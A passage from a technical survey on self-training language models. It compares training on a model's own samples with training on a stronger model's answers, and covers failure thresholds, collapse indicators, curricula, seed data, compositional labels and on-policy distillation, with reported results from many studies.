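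Llama, Zephyr and Phi-2 differ in family, size and earlier training as well as in how often they write good answers. Size alone can't explain the pattern, because Pythia-6.9B is almost as large as Zephyr but started at 1.8% and never rose above 2.8%. Earlier preference training is harder to rule out. Llama was the only one of the five models known to have had preference training on human judgements, and the only one that did better in the first round with its own answers than with outside ones.

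Answer length is another possible cause. Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters at the start. They grew to 1,903 characters after a round with outside answers, but only to 1,278 after a round with its own. Llama's answers already averaged 1,924 characters, and outside answers shortened them to 1,605. Zephyr may have partly learned from UltraFeedback to write fuller answers, which were rare in its own samples. AlpacaEval's adjustment corrects for a judge's bias toward length itself, but fuller answers can also be better.

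### Answers from a much larger model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *InCo-DPO* with different outside answers, which came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in the main comparisons. They drew five answers per prompt from each source, scored them with a reward model and paired the best with the worst.

The weaker starting model, a supervised version of Mistral-7B, improved much more with the outside answers than with its own. The Zephyr checkpoint above is also a supervised version of Mistral-7B and comes from the same project, so this result is closer to a replication than to evidence from a new model. It also counts against diversity as the full explanation, because here the answers of a single outside model did help. Choosing the best and worst of five answers probably gave the pairs more contrast than two unselected samples have.

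The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for models that were already instruction-tuned. For the last column, the larger model wrote only the first few tokens of each answer, and the model being trained wrote the rest.

| Model | Start | Outside answers | Own answers | Own answers with borrowed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.9% | 65.8% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.6% | 46.9% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
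| Gemma-2-2B | – | 50.7% | 50.4% | 56.1% |
| SmolLM2-135M | – | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The two larger models did slightly better with their own answers, but answers from both sources helped a lot. Llama's advantage of 1.2 points is much smaller than the 6.3 points in Sun and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the outside answers were better here. The choice of outside model also matters. For Gemma-2-9B, replacing Qwen2.5-72B with another model of about 70 billion parameters lowered the result from 65.8% to 57.2%.

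Gemma-2-2B is smaller than Phi-2 but did equally well with its own answers and with outside ones, so a small model does not necessarily need outside answers. SmolLM2, which is tiny, scored 0.2 points higher with its own answers, contrary to the general pattern, but on 805 prompts that difference amounts to only one or two answers.

The experiment with borrowed openings comes close to separating the effect of answer quality from that of distribution mismatch. Wang, Li and colleagues scored how typical each answer was of the model in training, with values near 1 for answers it could easily have written. For Gemma-2-9B, its own answers scored 0.91 and those of Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.54. With a borrowed opening of two to eight tokens, the score was still 0.90, but the average reward rose from 0.147 to 0.150, most of the way to the larger model's 0.151, and the win rate rose by 3.5 points. Better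 answers therefore seem to help when they stay close to what the model would write itself. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because they searched for the best learning rate and opening length for this method but used published settings for training on the model's own answers.

### Loops that fail to start

The observation that a model can be too weak to learn from its own samples goes back to STaR. Zelikman and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-2 could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic. They concluded that a starting model must do better than chance when its prompt contains a few worked examples.

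GPT-J, the larger model, was also weak at arithmetic. It added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time and almost never succeeded with longer ones. Each round of training used 10,000 problems, about a fifth of them with two-digit numbers, so even a success rate just below 1% would have produced about 20 correct solutions. After one round, its accuracy on two-digit addition was 32%. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy on adding numbers of one to five digits was 89.5%.

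GPT-J also benefited from having one-digit sums among its problems and from being able to retry failed problems with the correct answer in view. Without the retries, it learned in stages, and its accuracy on sums of a given length stayed low until it could do sums one digit shorter. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a recent failure of the same kind. A model made no progress for 156 steps on a task far beyond its ability, and the same set-up began to work only when training started with easier tasks.

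*Trust Your Instincts* (2026) similarly trains robot-control models on their own attempts, using the model's confidence as the label. On a set of long tasks, the success rate of a model that had seen only one demonstration fell from 17.3% to 11.0%. Its attempts often didn't cover the whole task, so they contained little useful data about the later steps. The researchers infer that self-improvement requires a minimum level of competence, though a single failed case isn't enough to determine that level.

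The robot model started with a success rate far above GPT-J's 1%, yet training on its own samples failed, while GPT-J's self-training succeeded. The most important difference is probably how the samples were labelled. STaR keeps only solutions that end in the known correct answer, while a label based on confidence can favour a failed attempt. No single starting success rate can therefore serve as the threshold for every self-training loop.

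The weakest models also tend to gain least when the model checks its own work, as the verification failures described earlier would suggest. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3 models of three sizes answer questions without known solutions. Each model checked its answers in three ways, repeated each check up to five times and kept an answer only if it passed every time. The four-billion-parameter model improved by 10.0 points on one mathematics competition and 6.7 on another. The 0.6-billion model gained less, and less consistently. The eight-billion model also improved, but by less than the four-billion model, so a stronger starting model did not always gain more. When the four-billion model trained on unfiltered answers, its coding score fell below its starting level.

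Self-distillation shows a similar dependence on size. In this method, a model makes predictions with extra information, such as a worked example, and is then trained on those predictions without that information. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), this scored below ordinary supervised training at three billion parameters, but four points above it at seven billion and seven points above it at 14 billion. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a clear advantage over GRPO for larger Qwen3 models, a slight one for smaller models and a disadvantage for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both papers attribute the weaker results to small models making poor use of the extra information, which makes their predictions less useful as training data.

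### The Model Collapse Step

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the source of the theorem about the first majority answer, proposes a way to predict which of several starting models will gain most from reinforcement learning with true answers, using less compute than full training runs. It trains each model on its own majority votes and counts the steps until this training breaks down. A model that lasts longer should gain more from training with true answers.

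The Model Collapse Step is the first training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of sampled solutions that get the same reward from the majority vote as they would from the true answer. Suppose five of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer, one is correct and two have other wrong answers. The vote rewards the five and gives the correct solution no reward. Only the other two get the reward they should, which is zero, so reward accuracy is 25%. For it to fall below 1%, nearly all the solutions to each problem must agree on a wrong answer, so the indicator marks a very late point in the collapse.

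The researchers compared seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. For each, they measured the collapse step and the improvement on a 2024 mathematics competition after one pass of training on about 17,000 problems with true answers. They describe the correlation between the two as strong. The collapse step also predicted the improvement more reliably than a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rate in 256 attempts and in one.

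With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, three of the seven models lasted 14, 19 and 22 steps, and the other four lasted 112, 128, 172 and 195. If the four durable models also gained more, any indicator that separated them from the three fragile ones would correlate well with the gains. Seven models are too few to show whether the indicator can rank candidates within a group, which a developer choosing between two good models needs. The competition also has only 30 problems, so solving one more adds 3.3 points.

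Averaged over the seven models, measuring the collapse step took 5.6 times fewer tokens than a full training run. A full pass takes about 530 steps, so stopping at step 14 saves 97% of them and stopping at step 195 saves 63%. The saving is smallest for the models that a developer would most want to use.

The training uses only votes, but finding the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% still requires an answer key, because the researchers define reward accuracy by comparing the votes with the true answers. They nevertheless present it as an advantage that the indicator needs no true answers.

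The indicator is also hard to use when models differ in size. In separate runs, Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B, and a three-billion-parameter relative of Llama outlasted its eight-billion version by about 40 steps, so a literal reading of the indicator would favour the smaller model in each pair. A smaller model may have more room to improve, but that doesn't make it the better choice for a developer who cares about the final result.

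Comparisons within a model family are more convincing. The base Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version with supervised training improved at first and collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200, while that of a related model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 80% throughout.

*A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (2026) uses a different early indicator. Before any training, it measures how much better a model performs when it can see another solution and some feedback. Across four sizes of Qwen3, this initial gap accounted for 97.7% of the variation in the final improvement, although the linear fit is based on only four points from one model family.

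### What causes the difference?

The strongest evidence that the starting model matters comes from the two orders of training for Zephyr. Both used the same architecture, model size, prompts and labeller. Training on outside answers for one round more than doubled what Zephyr then gained from training on its own answers. This shows that something about a model's current state affects how useful its samples are. The important factor may not be the probability of good answers, because the same round also changed the length and style of Zephyr's answers.

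Clay and colleagues came closer to isolating that probability when they made one line from a film more or less likely before training, but their task was artificial. A comparable experiment on open-ended answers would need several versions of one model that write good answers at different rates but whose answers match in length and style, and none of the comparisons in this section used such a set.

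Comparisons between different models are much weaker evidence, as the work on DeepSeek-R1 shows. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and 47.0% after reinforcement learning on its own samples. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that smaller models do better with a stronger model's answers. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, lists a later reinforcement learning method that reached 60.4% from the same base model, so about half the gap came from the training method. The survey also lists MiMo, a seven-billion-parameter model that reached 56.4% with reinforcement learning alone, which shows that a better-prepared small model can outscore a larger one trained with a less effective method.

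The method's effect can also depend on the model's size. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to write code using rewards from a checker. One remedy for collapse raised the three-billion-parameter model's final score from 4.9% to 9.5%, but made no measurable difference to the seven-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model's own answers help because they are familiar or because they are good. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs in several languages. Answers from a different model improved it by at most 1.7 points, much less than its own answers did, and the paper attributes this difference to the origin of the data rather than its quality. However, the outside answers came from a three-billion-parameter model, so the larger model may not have had much to learn from them.

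*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives better evidence for the value of familiarity. It measures how well each teacher's training signal agrees with the update direction that leads to more correct answers. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the agreement was two to three times higher when the teacher was the same model shown one of its own correct solutions than when the teacher was a larger model. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, an outside teacher did best on one of the tasks. This seems to reverse Sun and colleagues' finding that weaker models needed outside answers. But the smaller model's advantage required correct solutions of its own, which a poorly aligned model lacks. The paper also measures single updates rather than final scores.

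Training on another model's answers can also fail. In *Plan Before Search* (2026), which trained models to plan and carry out web searches, supervised training on examples from a 72-billion-parameter model could still make later reinforcement learning unstable. Examples from a small model, which were closer to what the trained models could produce themselves, worked well. This fits the result with borrowed openings, where the best data combined better answers with text the model could easily have written.

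The theory leads to a similar expectation. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite work in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model matched or beat reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning succeeds only when the base model is already highly capable.

### Larger models and unfamiliar tasks in 2026

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Larger and newer models can already answer many more prompts well, so their own samples are more often useful. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) ran the same loop on two 27-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, having each analyse and repair its failed attempts at tasks for AI agents. The newer model solved more tasks at the start and still improved substantially. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, its score rose from 59.4% to 75.8% because it solved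 27 tasks it had first failed. That gain measures how well a model can repair known failures, which is easier than learning to solve tasks it has never seen.

*LegoEnv* (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 1,516 simulated environments for agents. It kept 220 that a teacher model had failed to solve in eight attempts, so that the model in training could explore. The pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 steps and then stopped improving, although the training reward kept rising. The gains were not statistically significant, and the overall pass rate can't show whether the model learned anything from the 220 unsolved environments.

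*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) includes an experiment on two software problems, each of which Qwen3.5-4B had failed in all 64 attempts. These failures gave GRPO no learning signal, so the researchers instead trained the model on its own reviews of the failed attempts, separately for each problem. After 40 updates, it solved one problem 1.75% of the time and the other 3.29%.

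The reviews may well have helped, but chance could account for much of the change. A frozen model with these success rates would have a 32% chance of failing all 64 attempts on the first problem and a 12% chance on the second.

Developers still use outside answers to train models on unfamiliar tasks. *TRACE* (2026) trains a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to find the causes of changes in business-style data tables, and uses 1,200 correct solutions from Claude Opus 4.8 as one of two starting points for reinforcement learning. The models trained in these 2026 experiments are all much smaller than the leading systems. A leading system would probably solve many of these tasks from the start, so testing it for this effect would require tasks that it almost never solves.

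## Ways to improve the early rounds

A modest improvement to the starting model can make the first round much more productive. If preparation raises the weak model's share of good answers from 1% to 5%, the best of eight samples is good 34% of the time instead of 8%. With the judge from the earlier examples, 32% of the accepted answers are good instead of 8%. The preparation can use human data, easier tasks or a stronger model, which differ in cost.

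### Seed data and replay

A seed set is a small amount of human data that the model trains on before the loop begins. Replay means mixing some of that data into later rounds so that the model never trains only on its own labels.

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, used both with diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of DPO on 50,000 human preference pairs, about 6% of those in a large public dataset. Each later round has four steps:

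1. The current model generates eight images for each of 10,000 to 20,000 new prompts.
2. It scores them with an implicit reward. The procedure adds noise ε to an image and lets the current model and the original model predict that noise. If ε_θ and ε_ref are the two predictions, the reward is approximately −(β/2)·(‖ε − ε_θ‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref‖²), averaged over ten draws of noise. An image scores well if training has made the model's prediction more accurate.
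3. The images with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair.
4. The model trains on these pairs together with human pairs from the seed set, at a ratio of human to generated pairs of 0.25.

The table shows the results on 500 test prompts. All four columns are automatic scores, and higher is better.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
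| Seed set only | 20.80 | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| Round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 5.46 | 26.49 |
| Round 2 | 20.95 | 0.173 | 5.47 | 26.65 |
| Round 3 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| About 800,000 human pairs, no loop | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |

After three rounds, the model outscored the one trained on the full human dataset on three of the four metrics, though by only 0.01 on aesthetics.

To test replay, He and colleagues left the human pairs out of the second round. ImageReward reached 0.156 instead of 0.173, and HPSv2 26.55 instead of 26.65. They describe this as a significant drop, but both scores were still higher than after the first round. Only PickScore fell below its first-round level, from 20.89 to 20.86. They also report that images generated from different noise became more alike and that the implicit reward became less accurate, which are early signs of collapse. Replay therefore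 seems to help, but they tested only one round without it, which isn't enough to measure its effect over many rounds.

The same loop also improved a model trained on the full human dataset. Two rounds raised its ImageReward by 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the model trained on the small seed set. This is weak evidence that a better starting model gains more, because the HPSv2 gains were about equal and the prompts came from a different source.

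For language models, the seed data are often demonstrations. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was trained on filtered samples as seed data before reinforcement learning. A developer can also use the human-labeling budget during the loop to buy true labels for selected problems.

A model trained on its own samples can pick up the quirks of a small seed set. In *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answers questions with 16 written principles and a few example answers in its prompt, then trains to give the same answers without them. The researchers first used the same five examples throughout, two of which were refusals. After three rounds, 60.4% of the model's answers were refusals. When the researchers instead drew four examples at random for each batch from a pool of 48 that included five refusals, the rate fell to 23.4%. Either the greater variety or the smaller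 share of refusals could explain the improvement. The pool took little work to build because ChatGPT wrote about half of it, though people wrote the rest and revised all of it.

### Easier tasks first

*Step-On-Feet Tuning* also changes the order of the questions. If the model answers hard questions in the first round, it trains on many bad answers, so the method starts with questions that are easy for the model and leaves the hard ones until the model has improved.

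It measures difficulty by perplexity. For an answer of N tokens, this is

( Π 1/P(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1)) )^(1/N)

where w_i is the i-th token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 4 means that it was about as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The model answers all 7,500 questions once, and the researchers sort the questions by the perplexity of these answers and divide them into one batch per round.

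| Rounds | TruthfulQA, random order | TruthfulQA, easy to hard | HHH, random order | HHH, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.1% | 44.9% | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| 5 | 45.5% | 45.6% | 67.1% | 71.5% |
| 7 | 44.8% | 47.4% | 67.9% | 71.0% |

Both tests are multiple-choice, one measuring truthfulness and the other helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Sorting helped in all six comparisons, but the largest difference, 4.4 points, amounts to only about ten questions.

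Even with this order, the model's written answers later got worse, becoming first longer and then shorter. The researchers use the probability of the token that ends an answer as a warning sign. In the seven-round run, this probability rose from 8.4% to 28.6% by the fifth round on a set of neutral multiple-choice questions, and they recommend stopping at such a point.

Perplexity measures only the model's confidence. If a poorly aligned model almost always answered questions about stains with lists of further questions, sorting by perplexity would treat the stain questions as easy. Sorting this way is safer once a seed set or a good prompt has made most of the model's confident answers acceptable.

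Some tasks have a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the model, such as the number of digits in an addition problem. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a network with only 14 million parameters on two million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits. In each round, the network answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer than before and trained on its own answers. It also kept training on the original problems and those from earlier rounds, a form of replay. Eventually it added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

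That experiment used numbers written with the last digit first, which makes addition easier for such networks. With numbers in the usual order, the network deteriorated within ten rounds. Lee and colleagues noticed that wrong answers were often too short, so they discarded any answer much shorter than the longest one in its batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits.

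Multiplication needed a stronger filter. Lee and colleagues trained five copies of the network from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four copies agreed. When multiplying a five-digit and a six-digit number, the copies were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. This method takes five times as much training compute. Voting among separately trained copies probably filters better than voting among samples from a single model, because those samples tend to repeat the model's mistakes.

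In these experiments, each new level was only slightly harder than the last, so the model could already solve part of it. A developer needs a way to make problems slightly harder on demand, which is simple for addition but much less so for open-ended advice.

### When no answer earns a reward

Easier tasks matter most when the model never solves the task that the developer cares about. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this case with puzzles on star-shaped graphs. Each graph has a centre with ten branches of ten nodes, and the model receives a shuffled list of the connections. It must write the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch, and only a completely correct path earns a reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, although a model that picked a branch at random and followed it without mistakes would succeed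 one time in ten.

As expected, ordinary reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO made no progress. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three methods that give more detailed rewards or encourage variety, but none of the models trained with them solved any test puzzles.

**VinePPO** rewards individual steps. It completes the answer several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, and the step's credit is the difference between the two success rates. If every completion fails, the credit is zero.

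**Progress rewards** use a second model, called the prover, for these completions. Prakash and Buvanesh trained two provers that could solve 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. Steps then received some credit about half the time or more, but the model's answers degenerated into repeated words and characters. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained. A step may help a strong prover but not a model that can't continue from it.

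**Best-of-N-aware training** trains the model to succeed at least once in several attempts, which should favour variety. When the model nearly always fails, the method gives very large weights to failed answers, which again led to repetition. A strong penalty for diverging from the reference model stopped the repetition, but the model still learned nothing.

All four methods solved smaller puzzles with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, so a broken implementation doesn't explain the failures on the large puzzles. Denser rewards help only if some continuation succeeds.

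Mixing easier puzzles into the training set worked without any change to the algorithm, as long as the puzzles were hard enough:

| Easier puzzles in the mix | Did the model learn the hard puzzles? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | Yes | Searched branches and backtracked |
| Two branches of five nodes | No | Often tried only two branches |
| Five branches of two nodes | No | Looked up the answer in the list |
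| All of the above | Yes | Solved every kind in the mix |

The model learned a method that was enough for the easier puzzles. These had only two branches, so it never had to search further and did not learn how. Developers can rarely predict which level of difficulty will teach the right method, and Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every level available.

One prover in the study trained only on the puzzles with five branches of five nodes, yet it solved about 65% of the hard ones, which suggests how much of the improvement came from transfer. At that success rate, hard puzzles produced plenty of rewards, so ordinary reinforcement learning could improve the model further. The study covers one task and one small model, and the puzzles require no outside knowledge. A model that lacks a fact would not learn it from easier questions about other facts.

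### Building labels from easier parts

When a hard problem consists of easier ones, the model can solve the parts separately and combine the results into a label. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for hard problems that come without answers. For example, a model that can add two-digit numbers can label 1133 + 2244 by computing 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 and joining the results into 3377. The model then trains to answer the whole problem directly, and in the next round this ability helps it label longer problems.

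Let ε be the share of problems for which the model gets at least one part wrong, and ξ the share for which the combining rule would give a wrong label even with correct parts. The labels are wrong on at most ε + ξ of the problems, so they are more accurate than the model's direct answers if those answers have an error rate above ε + ξ. Suppose a model can cross one room of a maze correctly 90% of the time but solves only 10% of five-room mazes directly. If its errors in different rooms are independent, combining five routes gives a correct label 59% of the time.

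Shin and colleagues describe three ways in which the method fails, each with a small network trained from scratch.

A weak starting model is a problem for this method too, although the model only has to be good at the parts. In the maze task, two starting networks crossed a single room correctly 79.9% and 99.4% of the time. After 12 rounds, they solved an average of 19.4% and 80.9% of mazes with 2 to 13 rooms. A large gap would be expected because errors in the parts accumulate. If the errors were independent, a five-room label would be right 33% of the time for the first network and 97% for the second.

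The combining rule can also be wrong. For 1160 + 2245, adding the parts separately gives 33 and 105, which the rule joins into 33105 instead of 3405 because it ignores the digit carried from one part to the next. Without a filter, accuracy improved at first and then declined. When Shin and colleagues excluded all problems with such a carry, progress resumed, and the network even learned to solve the excluded kind of problem, perhaps because it had seen carries elsewhere in the numbers.

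Finally, correct labels may not cover everything the model needs to learn. One task asks for the longest run of a repeated symbol. The strings 01111 and 11200 have longest runs of four and two, so the rule gives four for the combined string, but the run of ones across the join has six. Removing such cases leaves only correct labels, but the network is then trained on no runs across the join longer than those in the parts. Its overall accuracy was high, but its accuracy approached zero when the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in the parts.

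The same limits appeared with pretrained models. Qwen3.5-2B learned 119 individual text-processing commands, then trained on chains of two to four commands that it had assembled from its own answers. On chains of two to six commands, it scored 88% when all the commands had appeared in training chains but only 46% when none had, although it knew each command individually. In a question-answering task, the first combined labels were 45% correct for the 2B model and 65% correct for the 9B model, and the smaller model gained less.

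Imperfect labels can still get reinforcement learning started. On chains of five string operations, a small network never produced a correct answer, so it never received a reward. After a short phase of supervised training on combined labels, 77% of which were correct, it improved steadily. On short Python programs, reinforcement learning also worked without the supervised phase, but adding it roughly halved the number of tokens needed. Training with this phase reached 55.6% on half the budget, compared with 54.3% on the full budget without it.

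The main drawback is that someone has to supply the decomposition and the combining rule. In the question-answering task, the dataset came with annotations that split each question into steps. Few open-ended requests can be split so easily. For example, advice on removing a wine stain consists of steps, but whether one step is right depends on the others.

### A teacher that scores the student's own answers

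If a stronger model is available, it can judge the weak model's answers token by token. This is on-policy distillation. The weak model, called the student, writes an answer y to prompt x. The stronger model, called the teacher, does not write anything. It computes how likely it would have been to produce each token at that point, and the token's reward is

A_t = log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

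where π_T is the teacher, π_S is the student, y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. Training makes a token more likely if A_t is positive and less likely if it is negative. The average of the summed rewards over the student's answers is −KL(π_S ‖ π_T), so maximising it moves the student towards the teacher.

Suppose the student's answer to the wine question recommends cold water and then a hot iron. If the student gives "cold" a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the token's reward is +1.1. If the student gives "iron" 50% and the teacher gives it 2%, the reward is −3.2. Supervised training on the same answer would reinforce both words.

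Unlike the target distribution in the first section, the teacher's distribution does not contain the starting model as a factor, so the teacher's most common answer can be a useful reply that the student almost never writes. The student can also learn before it has produced a complete good answer, as with the single-step rewards that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analysed. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation.

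The method's weak point is that the teacher has to continue from the student's text. Suppose the student is asked how to remove a stain and lists three questions about laundry instead of answering. Even for a good teacher, a fourth question may then be the most likely continuation. The teacher's probabilities would reflect how such a list continues and provide little information about how to remove the stain.

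Li and colleagues measured the effect on mathematics problems. They cut off long student answers at different points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's continuations were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's own. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was two points. Some decline is unavoidable because less of the answer remains to be changed, but it means the teacher can do little once a student has gone far in the wrong direction. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it became unstable late in the run. With the 15,000-token limit, the student's uncertainty rose first at the ends of answers and then spread towards their beginnings.

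### Guiding the first answers

One remedy is to let the teacher influence the student's early answers as the student writes them. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation*, draw each token from a mixture of the two models,

μ(v) ∝ π_S(v)^(1−w) · π_T(v)^w

where v is a possible next token and w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the student writes alone, and at w = 1 the teacher does. At every position, the procedure finds the largest w for which KL(μ ‖ π_S) stays within a fixed budget. This mixture is as close to the teacher as the budget allows. The budget shrinks in a straight line to zero over the first 15 to 50 training steps, after which the student writes all its answers by itself.

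In an invented example, a wine answer can begin with one of three words. With a budget of 0.01, w comes out at about 0.10:

| First word | Student | Teacher | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is" (a further question) | 90% | 5% | 86% |
| "Just" (a vague reply) | 9% | 15% | 12% |
| "Blot" (a useful reply) | 1% | 80% | 2% |

Small changes to each token add up. Plyusov and colleagues prove that the divergence over an answer is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. A budget of 0.01 per token therefore allows a total divergence of up to 10 over a 1,000-token answer, which is more than the 3.9 that separated the target from the weak model in the earlier three-answer example.

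The first answers improved with guidance. In one example from the first training step, the student's answer to a problem about number bases drifted into daily life during COVID-19, while the guided answer stayed on the equation. The teacher and the student were more likely to reach the correct solution when they continued from guided text.

Guidance had only a small effect on the final model. When Qwen3-8B taught the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the average score over five mathematics tests was 33.2% with guidance and 32.3% without. For a smaller pair of models, the averages over four tests were 44.4% and 44.0%. Plyusov and colleagues tried 15 combinations of budget and duration for their method and reported the checkpoint that did best on these same tests, but they tried only one configuration of plain distillation. Choosing the best of 15 could account for much of the difference.

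Lowering the student's sampling temperature at the start, which makes its answers less random, gave 32.8% and 44.0%. This needs no help from the teacher while the student writes, whereas guidance requires both models in memory at once and makes the teacher process the answer one token at a time instead of all at once afterwards. This overhead ends when the guidance budget reaches zero.

### Training on the teacher's answers first

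Li and colleagues tried a cold start, ordinary supervised training on the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation begins. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, wrote 200,000 answers to mathematics problems, and the student, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, trained on them. The student then went through distillation on about 30,000 other prompts. A second copy of the student went straight to distillation with the same prompts and teacher. The copy with the cold start performed better from the start of distillation to the end.

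To explain the difference, Li and colleagues measured overlap, the share of the student's most likely next tokens that are also among the teacher's most likely ones. The cold start raised overlap from the beginning, so more of the teacher's corrections applied to tokens the student might choose. In another experiment, training only on the shared tokens worked about as well as training on all the student's likely tokens. However, the student with the cold start had also learned from 200,000 additional answers, and the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from this extra training and how much from higher overlap.

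Zephyr similarly gained more from its own answers after a round of training on outside ones. But two other studies found no benefit from a supervised phase. Plyusov and colleagues tested one with base models and at most 12,800 teacher answers, and the final averages, 32.2% and 43.4%, were slightly below those of plain distillation. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, added one pass of training on teacher answers to their own method, and the final result got worse for both pairs of models they tried.

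The size of the supervised phase and the type of student probably explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues used far more answers than Plyusov and colleagues and started from a base model. The students in Zhao and colleagues' test had already learned to follow instructions, and the supervised phase raised their overlap with the teacher by less than one percentage point. A supervised phase seems worthwhile if it brings the student noticeably closer to the teacher, but a small one may only disrupt the student's existing abilities.

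### The cost of outside answers

Training on a stronger model's text can make a student model worse if that text is very different from what the student would write. In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), supervised training on medical demonstrations lowered a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on medical questions from 26.7% to 16.0%.

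Koh and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter model on 23 mathematics datasets of equal size and measured its accuracy on five tests of other abilities. The model lost more of these abilities when training moved it further from its original distribution, with a rank correlation of −0.85. In a second experiment, they compared three kinds of solutions to the same collection of mathematics problems: DeepSeek-R1's complete reasoning, only its final write-up, and the model's own correct solutions. Training on the model's own solutions gave the best results in mathematics and harmed its coding the least, but this option requires a model that can already solve the problems.

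Distilling from a higher-scoring teacher doesn't always improve the student. Li and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had already improved through reinforcement learning, and a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher but had not had that training. On-policy distillation lowered the student's performance to roughly its level before reinforcement learning. The method trains the student to copy the teacher's behavior, whether or not that behavior is the reason for the teacher's higher score.

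Two studies from October 2026 try to keep the training text close to the student's own output, but they differ on who should write it.

In Semi-OPD, Zhao and colleagues sample one answer per prompt from the initial student, score these answers once with the teacher, and reuse them throughout training. The loss is the same as in on-policy distillation, and only the source of the answers differs. Because the answers stay fixed while the student changes, the data become more off-policy with every step.

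Training on stored answers gave better results than training on fresh ones for 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs, and was up to 11.4 times faster. One student, Qwen3-1.7B, started at 9.0% on a set of mathematics competitions. It reached 39.8% with stored answers and 26.2% with fresh ones, even though the fresh answers were allowed to be four times as long. When both had the same length limit, the gap was 9.5 points.

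The advantage of stored answers over fresh ones was largest when the student and teacher overlapped least (correlation −0.73). Zhao and colleagues argue that this happens because a student's fresh answers grow longer during training and drift further from anything the teacher would write, which makes the teacher's scores less useful. Stored answers are usually shorter and can't drift. When the researchers switched from stored to fresh answers partway through, students with low overlap fell back to about the level they would have reached with fresh answers alone. An early gain can therefore disappear if the cause of the bad samples remains.

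In SynthSelf, a method from Koh and colleagues, a slightly larger model from the student's family receives a question and a correct demonstration, and restates the demonstration in its own words. A filter keeps the new version if its final answer matches the original, and the student then trains on it with ordinary supervised training. The idea is that related models phrase things similarly, so the student receives correct content in a familiar form.

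Averaged over four sets of tasks and three student sizes (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters), accuracy on the new tasks was 34.2% before training, 52.2% after training on the original demonstrations and 56.4% after training on the rewritten ones. Accuracy on older abilities fell from 42.8% to 40.5% with the originals but only to 41.7% with the rewritten ones.

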